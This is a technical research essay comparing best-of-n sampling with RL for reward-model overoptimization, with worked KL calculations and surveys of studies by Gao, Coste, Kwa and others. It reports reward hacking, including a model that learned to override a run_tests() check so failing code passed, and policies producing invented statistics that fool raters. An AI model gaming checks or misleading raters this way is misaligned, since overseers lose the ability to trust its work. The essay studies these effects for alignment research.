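If a base policy uses a trick in one in a million answers, a policy that uses it half the time must have a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 6.2 nats. It achieves this minimum if it makes the trick more likely and keeps the relative proportions of all other answers the same. Best-of-n reaches 6.2 nats at an n of about 1,360, but 1,360 draws from the base policy contain the trick at most 0.14% of the time.

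| Starting probability | Least KL to reach half (nats) | Best-of-n at that KL | Highest share best-of-n can reach | Draws needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | n ≈ 13 | 12% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | n ≈ 135 | 1.3% | about 6,930 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | n ≈ 1,360 | 0.14% | about 693,000 |

The gap widens as the trick becomes rarer. When p falls by a factor of 100, the number of draws that best-of-n needs rises by a factor of 100, but the minimum KL divergence rises by only 2.3 nats because it depends on the logarithm of p.

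RL can reinforce a trick only after the policy has sampled it. A run with 200 steps and 256 answers per step produces 51,200 answers. The chance that any of them contains a one-in-a-million trick is about 5%, unless training can approach the trick gradually.

RL could move a policy further than selection can if the trick it learns is a combination of simpler features. Suppose a persuasive false argument has six features, such as a named source, precise figures and a consistent line of reasoning. Each occurs in one answer out of ten, independently of the others, so all six occur together once in a million answers. If the reward model rewards each feature separately, RL can reinforce them separately, since every batch contains many examples of each. Raising each one from 10% to 90% would put all six in 53% of answers, at a KL divergence of 10.5 nats from the original policy. Best-of-n needs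 a single draw that contains all six. At 10.5 nats, which corresponds to about 103,000 draws, it succeeds at most 10% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a related setting, where an answer's score is the average of the scores of its parts. There too, selecting whole answers becomes inefficient as they get longer.

However, best-of-103,000 would almost always find an answer with five of the six features. If an argument with five features persuades raters nearly as well as one with six, selection comes close to RL. If a single flaw lets them see that the argument is wrong, as contradictions in the starting policy's arguments did for the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues, RL has a large advantage.

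### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A policy can sometimes earn a much higher proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the gold reward and an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed. The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The paper proves that when the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

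Suppose the probability that the base policy's answer scores above s is 1/s². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand raises its average score by at least one point, at a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.006 nats. Scores above 10,000 occur once in a hundred million answers, and a policy that gives them once in ten thousand also gains at least a point, at a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats but makes the one-in-a-million answers at most twice as likely. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, these answers are no better by the gold reward.

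The exponential tilt breaks down when scores are heavy-tailed. The average Z is then infinite for every β, so no best policy exists and the proxy reward can always rise further. Kwa and colleagues point out that a real language model has a finite number of possible answers, so this is an approximation, but a good one if the highest scores are large enough.

Heavy-tailed errors can also undermine selection. Kwa and colleagues analyse keeping only answers that score above a threshold, a close relative of best-of-n. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the surviving answers falls back to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is then almost always the result of a large error. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and sufficiently light-tailed, heavier optimization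 by RL or selection keeps improving the gold reward, as long as that reward has no upper limit. If raters consistently favour invented statistics, the errors are not independent of the gold reward, so light tails alone would not rule out answers that fool raters.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. They used the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and that policy would gain less than 0.03 points. This makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for how those models would be exploited. But the tests covered only two fairly small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues warn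 that future ones may differ.

### Whether RL goes beyond the starting policy's reach

Researchers have argued over a closely related question in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Training a model with these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect judge.

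In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL policies with the policies they started from. The RL policies did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds, the starting policies overtook them on every benchmark. At k = 128, a 32-billion-parameter starting policy solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva mathematics benchmark than its RL counterpart. Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the starting policy had merely guessed the answers to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems it solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that RL made good reasoning easier to sample but did not create reasoning that the starting policy lacked.

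*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found a similar result with larger numbers of attempts. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the starting policy solved 93.3% given 8,192 attempts per problem, while a model with prolonged RL training solved 83.3%. On graph colouring puzzles, the trained model answered 96% correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the starting policy. Even a gain this large can come from raising the probability of answers the starting policy could already reach.

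If RL produced an exact tilt, pass@k could not fall for any k, because correct answers earn the highest reward and a tilt would make them at least as likely as before on every problem. The measured losses therefore come from real training departing from an exact tilt. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. Its pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 dropped to 9.2%, so RL made the outcome it rewarded less common and did worse than selection would have.

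Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. They argue that pass@256 can fall even when the policy improves on some problems, because it gets worse on more of them. Early in training in their experiment, the policy began to solve a non-trivial fraction of the problems that the starting policy had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the starting policy could solve. When they restricted the updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting policy's level on difficult benchmarks.

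The starting policy might still have solved these problems with more attempts, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The same caution applies to *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which tested a model on mazes presented as images. Before RL, the model found no solution to mazes needing five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. After RL, it solved mazes of up to about six steps and about 10% of those with two turns. The paper infers a total absence of valid solutions before RL, but 512 failures on one maze rule out only a success rate above roughly 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

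Stronger evidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which a 4-billion-parameter model initially solved none of 100 test problems from one family of puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of RL, it solved all 100. Since all 12,800 initial attempts failed, the model's average starting success rate was probably below 0.03%, far too low for best-of-64 to help much.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, RL improved pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Standard mathematics benchmarks don't meet the first condition. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus and cites a proof by Davis and Recht that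 these RL algorithms cannot make progress if the starting policy never produces a correct answer.

How closely best-of-n can match RL at fooling raters also depends on how rare the rater-fooling answers are before RL. Persuasive writing is common in pretraining data, so rater-fooling may be more like mathematics than unfamiliar puzzles, and a fairly large n could find most of what RL finds. But a coherent defence of a specific wrong answer about a long passage may be rare even for a model trained on a lot of rhetoric. The experiments on correctness don't show which is true.

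### A loophole that training made common

One benchmark measures a bad behaviour before and after RL. *Steering RL Training* describes a set of programming problems with a faulty check. A function called run_tests() tests the model's code, but the model can define its own version that replaces the real one. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers trained it with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores several answers to each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. In every run, the model began exploiting the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its answers passed only because they replaced the function. Another 14% solved the problem correctly and replaced the function anyway,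 which earned no extra reward. Together, these made up 93% of its answers, about a thousand times the rate before training. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never exploited it.

At 256 answers per step, a rate of 0.09% produces roughly one exploit attempt every four steps, enough for RL to find and reinforce. With the same check, best-of-n would need about 2,950 draws per problem to return an attempt 93% of the time, even if the check preferred such attempts to honest solutions. In fact, an honest solution earns the same reward, so on a problem the starting policy solves honestly in 10% of its answers, best-of-n would return an exploit less than 1% of the time for any n. On a problem it never solves honestly, best-of-64 would return one about 5.6% of the time. These figures assume the 0.09% rate is the same for every problem, which it may not be.

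RL also spread the behaviour to cases it had not directly rewarded. The training prompts always used the name run_tests, but the evaluation chose from ten similar names, and the trained model replaced those functions too. In another experiment, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every exploiting answer from the updates, but the exploitation rate still rose to 0.9%. They suggest that the training data still contained correct answers that also replaced the function, and that reinforcing these made outright exploitation more likely.

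## Matching the two at equal KL, equal proxy reward or equal win rate

Best-of-n can serve as a control for an RL policy only if both are under the same optimization pressure, and no single number measures that pressure. An experimenter can match the two on KL divergence, average proxy reward or win rate. Matching on each usually gives a different n, and the differences are sometimes large enough to reverse the result of the comparison.

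### Equal KL divergence

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone, but an experimenter has to estimate that of the RL policy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the usual recipe. One samples answers from the RL policy, adds up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to an answer's tokens, and subtracts the starting policy's total from the RL policy's. The estimate for a question x is the average over M sampled answers:

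KL ≈ (1/M) Σ log[π_RL(y_i|x) / π_start(y_i|x)].

If three answers give differences of 9, 7 and −1, the estimate is 5 nats. The −1 comes from an answer that training made less likely. The estimate is correct on average, but with few samples it can be negative, even though the true KL divergence never is.

The experimenter then finds the n for which log n − (n − 1)/n equals the KL estimate. For large n this expression is close to log n − 1, so n is roughly e^(KL+1). An estimate that is one nat too high therefore makes n about 2.7 times too large.

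Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured how large such errors are. They tuned a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The average KL divergence was 6.76 nats, which best-of-n reaches at an n of about 2,340. With a single sample per prompt, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, enough to move n by about 17%. Amini and colleagues reduced this to 0.11 with an estimator that computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled continuation and adds up the results. The estimator adds little computation and never gives a negative result.

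Some common shortcuts are much less accurate. Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) describes one that averages half the square of the log-ratio instead of the log-ratio itself. It works well for policies that are very close, such as those before and after a single update. In his example, the estimate is off by 0.2% when the true KL is 0.005 nats and by 25% when it is 0.5 nats. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the shortcut returns KL + KL²/2, so a policy at 10 nats would appear to be at 60.

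Coste and colleagues used this shortcut for their PPO runs, and their PPO plots extend to a KL reading of 150. Under the same normal assumption, that reading corresponds to a true KL divergence of about 16 nats. Matching a KL of 150 nats with best-of-n would require an n with 66 digits. Coste and colleagues warn that their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ.

Sampling settings can also spoil the match, because both KL divergences must be measured from the same starting distribution. Coste and colleagues normally generated answers with top-p sampling at 0.9, which cuts off the least likely tokens at each step, but turned it off during PPO training. The best-of-n formula gives the KL divergence from the distribution that the n answers are drawn from. If top-p sampling at 0.9 has truncated that distribution, its KL divergence from the full distribution can be as much as 0.105 nats per token,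 or 10.5 nats over a hundred tokens.

Even with a perfect estimate, the match soon requires too much compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to draw and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions, using a policy with only 1.4 billion parameters. The table scales those GPU hours in proportion to n.

| RL policy's KL (nats) | Matching n | GPU hours for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
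| 5 | 402 | 23 |
| 8.4 | 12,500 | 700 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 3,400 |
| 15 | 8.9 million | 500,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 74 million |

RL policies easily reach the KL values in the lower rows. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy at 2.5 nats would reach about 10 nats after twice as many steps, and the matching n would rise from 32 to 60,000. The remedy is to save checkpoints during training and compare best-of-n with an early one.

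### Nats that buy no reward

Comparing best-of-n and RL at equal KL tends to understate what the RL updates add. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises its KL divergence without raising the proxy or the gold reward. They advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods apply.

Suppose an RL policy matches best-of-64 except that it opens every answer with the same phrase, a habit that added 4.6 nats of KL in the earlier example. The n that matches the policy's KL then rises from 64 to about 6,500. If raters approve more wrong answers as selection gets heavier, best-of-6,500 will mislead them more than best-of-64 would. The RL policy will seem to mislead raters less by comparison, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that optimization pressure explains all of its effect on them.

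The error can also go the other way. Gao and colleagues add that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL. For example, the policy that raised its use of a persuasive trick from 1% of answers to half of them, at a KL of 1.6 nats, would be matched with best-of-13. The experimenter would then compare a heavily exploited reward model with a lightly exploited one and attribute the whole difference to the training.

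Matching on average KL divergence also ignores differences between questions. In the earlier example, where one question has a narrow score distribution and the other a wide one, it would give best-of-32 for both. That is far too weak a control on the question where the policy has moved as far as best-of-244.

Matching each prompt separately avoids this but needs many more samples. The 0.16-nat error that Amini and colleagues measured over 512 prompts implies an error of roughly 3.6 nats for one answer to one prompt. Estimating a single prompt's KL divergence to within a quarter of a nat would take about 200 answers, or about 100 with the token-level estimator. They also found that some prompts gave much noisier estimates than others.

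### Equal proxy reward

To match the two at equal proxy reward, the experimenter scores the RL policy's answers with the reward model it was trained against, leaving out any KL penalty, and averages the scores. The experimenter then samples one large batch from the starting policy and uses the subset weights that Nakano and colleagues introduced to compute the average score of best-of-n for every n. The matching n is the one at which the two averages agree. Both methods should answer the same questions, because the reward model's zero point can differ from one question to the next.

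When optimization is light, it's easier to fix n and choose the training checkpoint that matches it, because the first increases in n produce large jumps in score. If scores are normally distributed, going from one draw to two raises the average score of the selected response by 0.56 standard deviations, while an RL run passes through the values in between.

Comparing the two methods at equal proxy reward holds fixed the quantity they both optimize, so KL accumulated on an opening phrase no longer affects the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that the methods look much more alike when compared by proxy reward than by KL. They also describe how to put several reward models on one scale, by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero and then rescaling them so that score differences predict preferences correctly.

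The proxy reward that best-of-n can reach is limited because it selects among samples from the starting policy. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-1,000 gains 3.2 standard deviations and best-of-60,000 gains 4.3. Matching an RL policy that gains 6 would take an n of roughly 600 million. Beyond some checkpoint, then, no practical n matches the RL policy, and a comparison at the largest available n would put more optimization pressure on the RL policy than on its control.

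Two policies with the same average proxy reward can also have quite different distributions of scores. A policy that always scores 2 has the same average as one that scores 0 half the time and 4 the other half. If only answers that score above 3 fool raters, the first policy never fools them and the second might do so half the time. An experimenter would then see a large difference at equal proxy reward, although both policies' averages differ from the starting policy's by the same amount.

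The hardest problem is that the reward model's scores may be less accurate for one set of answers than for the other. Best-of-n picks from the starting policy's own answers, and reward models usually learn from answers of that kind. RL can produce kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and their scores may be too high. An RL policy that matches best-of-64 by score would then give answers that people like less. Its false positive rate might be lower for that reason alone, which would hide a real contribution from the updates. If the reward model instead scores a new style of argument too low and people find that style convincing, the comparison would overstate the updates' contribution.

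### Equal win rate

To match on win rate, the experimenter compares each RL answer with the starting policy's answers to the same question and counts how often the RL answer scores higher, with ties counting half. If the RL policy wins a share w of these comparisons, the matching n is w/(1 − w), so a win rate of 80% gives best-of-4.

Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate to the average score because human comparisons show only which answer people prefer. Any transformation of the scores that keeps their order fits the comparisons equally well, but it can change which policy has the higher average. In the example above, squaring the scores changes the averages from 2 and 2 to 4 and 8 but leaves every ranking, and therefore the win rate, the same.

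Whether this argument is decisive depends on how much one trusts the reward model's training formula. If the formula describes people correctly, the size of a gap is informative, but Gui and colleagues note that it is not obvious when it does. The win rate is the safer choice when the experimenter has only rankings or when the scores have an arbitrary scale.

Matching on win rate is imprecise at large n because the win rate saturates. Best-of-64 wins 98.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 wins 99.9%, so a large difference in optimization pressure changes the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 independent comparisons, an estimate around 98.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the matching n ranges from 51 to 86 within one standard error. An RL policy that truly matches best-of-1,000 has a 37% chance of losing none of its 1,000 comparisons, and the formula then gives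 an infinite n.

The win rate ignores margins, so an RL policy that wins some comparisons by a lot and narrowly loses others is matched to a small n. Averaging the win rate over questions can also mislead, because a policy that always wins on half the questions and is unchanged on the other half wins 75% of the time, the same as best-of-3 on every question.

### The same policy under three yardsticks

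If the starting policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution on every question, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from that policy, a win rate of 98.5% against it, and an average proxy reward 2.34 standard deviations above its average.

An exponential tilt of a normal distribution raises its mean and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. A shift of m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so at 2.75 nats the tilt has a mean of 2.34 standard deviations, slightly below that of best-of-64. The tilt's scores have a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.45 for best-of-64, so the tilt produces more poor answers and has a win rate of only 95.1%.

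Suppose an RL run has exactly the same scores as the tilt but a KL divergence of 15 nats instead of 3. The extra 12 nats come from changes in phrasing and formatting that don't affect the reward model's scores.

To compare the conclusions an experimenter would draw from each match, suppose that every answer to these questions is wrong, and that raters approve 40% of answers with an average score and 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation above that. The table shows the n found by matching on each measure and the false positive rate of best-of-n at that n.

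| Yardstick | n for the tilt | False positive rate of best-of-n | n for the wasteful run | False positive rate of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal KL | 41 | 62% | 8.9 million | 93% |
| Equal proxy reward | 64 | 63% | 64 | 63% |
| Equal win rate | about 20 | 59% | about 20 | 59% |

If raters respond only to what the score measures, the wasteful run has a false positive rate of 63%, and the updates have added nothing. Matching at equal proxy reward correctly shows that they added nothing. Matching at equal KL makes the run look 29 percentage points less misleading than best-of-n, and matching at equal win rate makes it look about 5 points more misleading.

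Suppose instead that the updates also taught the policy to write coherent arguments, and that raters notice the improvement but the reward model's scores don't reflect it. The false positive rate rises to 75%. At equal proxy reward, the RL policy is 12 points more misleading than best-of-n, which is the true contribution of the updates in this example. At equal win rate, the gap is 16 points. At equal KL, the RL policy looks 18 points *less* misleading, so an experimenter would conclude that RL makes answers safer than selection does.

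Matching at equal proxy reward gives the right result in this example partly because approval rises steadily with the score. If raters instead approve 90% of wrong answers that score above 3 and 40% of the rest, the false positive rate is 53% for the tilt and 44% for best-of-64. Their average scores are identical, and the nine-point gap comes from the wider spread of the tilt's scores. An experimenter can detect this by comparing the two score distributions as well as their averages, or by comparing false positive rates among answers with similar scores.

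### Choosing a yardstick

Equal proxy reward is the best primary match for testing whether optimization pressure is enough to explain misled raters. Both methods optimize this reward directly, and wasted KL, which doesn't raise the reward, leaves the match undistorted. Equal KL is more useful to a developer who limits how far a deployed policy may drift from the starting policy and wants to know which method misleads raters more within that limit. Wasted KL should count in that comparison because it uses up part of the limit. Equal win rate suits light optimization and reward models whose scale has no clear meaning.

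Comparing the two methods at a single matched point is unreliable under any of the three criteria, because errors in the estimated KL divergence or average score shift the match. The result can also depend on where the match falls. If the RL policy misleads raters less than best-of-n early in training and more later, a match near the crossover would show little or no difference, while matches before and after it would support opposite conclusions.

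An experimenter can avoid this by plotting the false positive rate against the average proxy reward, with one curve for several RL checkpoints and another for best-of-n at every n. If the curves stay together over the range that both methods reach, optimization pressure is enough to explain the results there. A gap that widens as the proxy reward rises would point to an additional effect of the RL updates. The best-of-n curve needs only one batch of answers per question, although raters still have to judge enough of them. The experimenter can then redraw both curves against KL divergence and win rate, without collecting new judgements, to see whether the ordering of the two methods depends on the measure used to match them.

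## Results with a reward model standing in for the human judge

Plotting gold reward against the amount of optimization takes very many judgements, because the effects are small and every point on the curve needs its own sample. Most researchers have therefore replaced people with a cheaper gold judge, such as a large reward model, an answer key or a simulator. Their experiments measure how best-of-n and RL exploit an imperfect reward model, but not how either method affects a person.

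### Small copies of a large judge

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind, using the prompts and training recipe of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold judge was the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing.

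They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, using a KL penalty in only one set of runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, but the gold reward averaged over many questions followed a smooth curve that rose and then fell, under both best-of-n sampling and RL.

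### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues described these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold reward was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for RL it was close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

They fitted α and β separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the early gain in gold reward and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

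With invented best-of-n values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gold reward is 0.54 at n = 16, peaks at 0.60 when n is about 147, then falls to 0.57 at n = 1,000 and 0.40 at n = 60,000. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so an experiment that stops at a few hundred draws could miss it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-60,000, about 10 nats. The formula extrapolated well in this fairly demanding test. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method, so an experimenter who wants to match the two methods on proxy reward has to measure it.

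The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold reward fell. For RL, a single value of α fitted every proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the large proxies barely beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than a smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

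### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise in the proxy reward has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, 80% of any gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. The rest comes from picking answers that the proxy happens to overrate. The gold reward would therefore keep rising as long as the proxy reward did.

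The fall must therefore come from a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. A reward model that has learned to associate figures and citations with good answers could similarly reward the invented statistics in the journal question.

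They expect α to reflect mainly the first kind of error and β the second, but they did not test this interpretation of the fit by manipulating the errors separately.

### Where RL and best-of-n differed

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL divergence, although it gave clean trends across runs of a single method.

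The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, but RL initially had a larger gap between the two rewards, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to produce the same improvement in gold reward. RL later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n did.

This result bears on whether optimization pressure is enough to explain misled raters. RL did worse than best-of-n under light optimization and better under heavy optimization. If weight updates made a policy much better at exploiting a reward model, the RL curve should instead lie below the best-of-n curve and fall further below it as the proxy reward rises. An experimenter who compared the two at only one matched point could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the point.

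Gao and colleagues did not explain the higher peak. It may occur because best-of-n searches for the reward model's errors on each question separately, so it can exploit a mistake that occurs only once. An RL policy uses the same weights for every question and mostly learns behaviors that raise reward across many of them. This would protect it from one-off errors, but not from general ones, such as overrating long answers or answers that contain statistics.

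The KL penalty complicates the comparison between RL and best-of-n. In the runs that varied it, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably change the gold reward. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so its effect on the gold reward resembled stopping the run early.

At equal proxy reward, a policy trained with a penalty would then do worse relative to best-of-n than the unpenalized policies in the main experiment did. Penalties are common in practice, so the similarity between the two methods may not hold in ordinary RLHF. Gao and colleagues mostly used default training settings and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to them.

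Developers can also limit overoptimization by collecting fresh comparisons during training and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their RL formula. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each round, the final gold reward is

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is higher than a single round would give by βd log k. They had not tested this prediction. It also assumes that the new labels are right, so if raters favour invented statistics, each new round of labels will teach the reward model to favour them too.

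### Both methods against the same noisy reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with open models and reproduced the main trends. Their starting policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and PPO for 3,000 steps.

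With accurate training labels, overoptimization under best-of-n was hard to see even at 12,500 draws. Flipping a quarter of the labels made it clearly visible. Experiments with a perfectly consistent judge may therefore underestimate how soon selection starts to do harm when the labels come from people.

Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on identical data, changing only the random seed, and some led to overoptimization while others did not. In one set, the copy with the worst loss on held-out comparisons was among those that did not lead to it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust. An experimenter comparing best-of-n with RL should therefore use the same copy for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with several copies.

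Coste and colleagues wanted to know whether a group of reward models is harder to exploit than one. They combined their five copies in three ways:

- The mean rule averages the five scores.
- The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance among the five scores, which penalizes answers that the copies disagree about.

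Under best-of-n, the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with accurate labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules removed overoptimization, while the mean rule still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization, but removed it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

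The table gives the share of questions on which the uncertainty-weighted rule's final answer had a higher gold reward than a single reward model's.

| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million, accurate labels | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 44 million, 25% wrong labels | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million, 25% wrong labels | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, 25% wrong labels | 73.8% | 63.1% |

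The group of five reward models helped PPO more in two rows and best-of-n more in the other two. If RL exploited single reward models much more than best-of-n does, the group should have helped PPO more in every row. This is weak evidence against that idea, because Coste and colleagues compared each method at the end of its own run and did not match the amount of optimization. For the same reason, the cause of the remaining overoptimization under PPO is unclear. RL may have found answers that fooled all five reward models, or it may have optimized further than best-of-n can with 12,500 samples.

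PPO pushed the policy toward answers on which the copies disagreed. When it optimized the average of the five scores, the variance among them grew almost threefold with accurate labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the uncertainty-weighted rule and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. However, the rule can detect an error only when the copies disagree. All five were trained on the same labels, so a consistent error in those labels would appear in every copy, and the variance would stay low.

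The two methods also failed in different ways. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 with a single reward model gave a short answer that named the right airport but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport, but its answer was several times longer, invented commuter rail lines and kept rephrasing the claim that the airport was a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the reward model had learned to favour long answers whatever their content. Best-of-n can only pick from answers the starting policy writes, whereas RL can make the policy write longer ones. Raters might find one kind of answer more convincing than the other, so two policies with similar gold rewards could still differ in how often they mislead people.

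### Overoptimization without any training

Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both measured falling judge scores under best-of-n, which establishes that overoptimization does not require weight updates. Later work has confirmed this with other judges and looked more closely at where the fall begins.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start with an example that one can solve exactly. The proxy reward of an answer is its quantile u, between 0 and 1. The gold reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. The gold judge therefore likes answers near the 92nd percentile best and gives nothing to the very top. The average gold reward of best-of-n is proportional to

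n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

It starts at 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and drops to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. The proxy reward rises throughout.

They also present a theorem that the average gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded gold reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. For example, suppose an answer is good if its quantile lies between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.998 and 0.9995, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 20% of the time at n = 2, 2% at n = 10, 47% at n = 1,000 and less than 1% at n = 10,000. The theorem holds if the gold reward rises and then falls as the quantile increases. Without that assumption, an experimenter who sees quality drop at moderate n can't infer that it will keep dropping.

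For their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reused the gold judge and answers from Coste and colleagues, with 800 questions and 12,600 answers to each. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. In many runs the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. This pattern was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs the gold reward fell from the first additional draw, so it was best not to select at all. In a few, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose at large n.

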